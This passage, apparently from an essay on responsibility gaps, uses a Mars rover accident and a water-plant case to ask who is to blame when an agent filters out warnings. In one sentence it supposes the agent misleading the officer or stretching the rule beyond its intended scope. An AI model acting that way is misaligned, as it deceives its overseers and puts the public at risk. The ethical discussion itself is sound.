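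When no manipulation is involved, a gap in responsibility may be the result of an ordinary accident. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole, because a sandstorm blocks the view and each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for that loss, and society bears it. The same is true at the plant if the connection failed despite regular inspections, but if someone skipped them, that person is to blame.

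If the officer agreed to the filter, she and her managers answer for the quality of the rule. Blame shifts to the developer if the agent applied the rule to a reading it was never meant to cover, or misled the officer when she set it. If the rule was sensible and the agent applied it correctly, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the company still has to explain to the town why it let anyone filter out warnings about the water.
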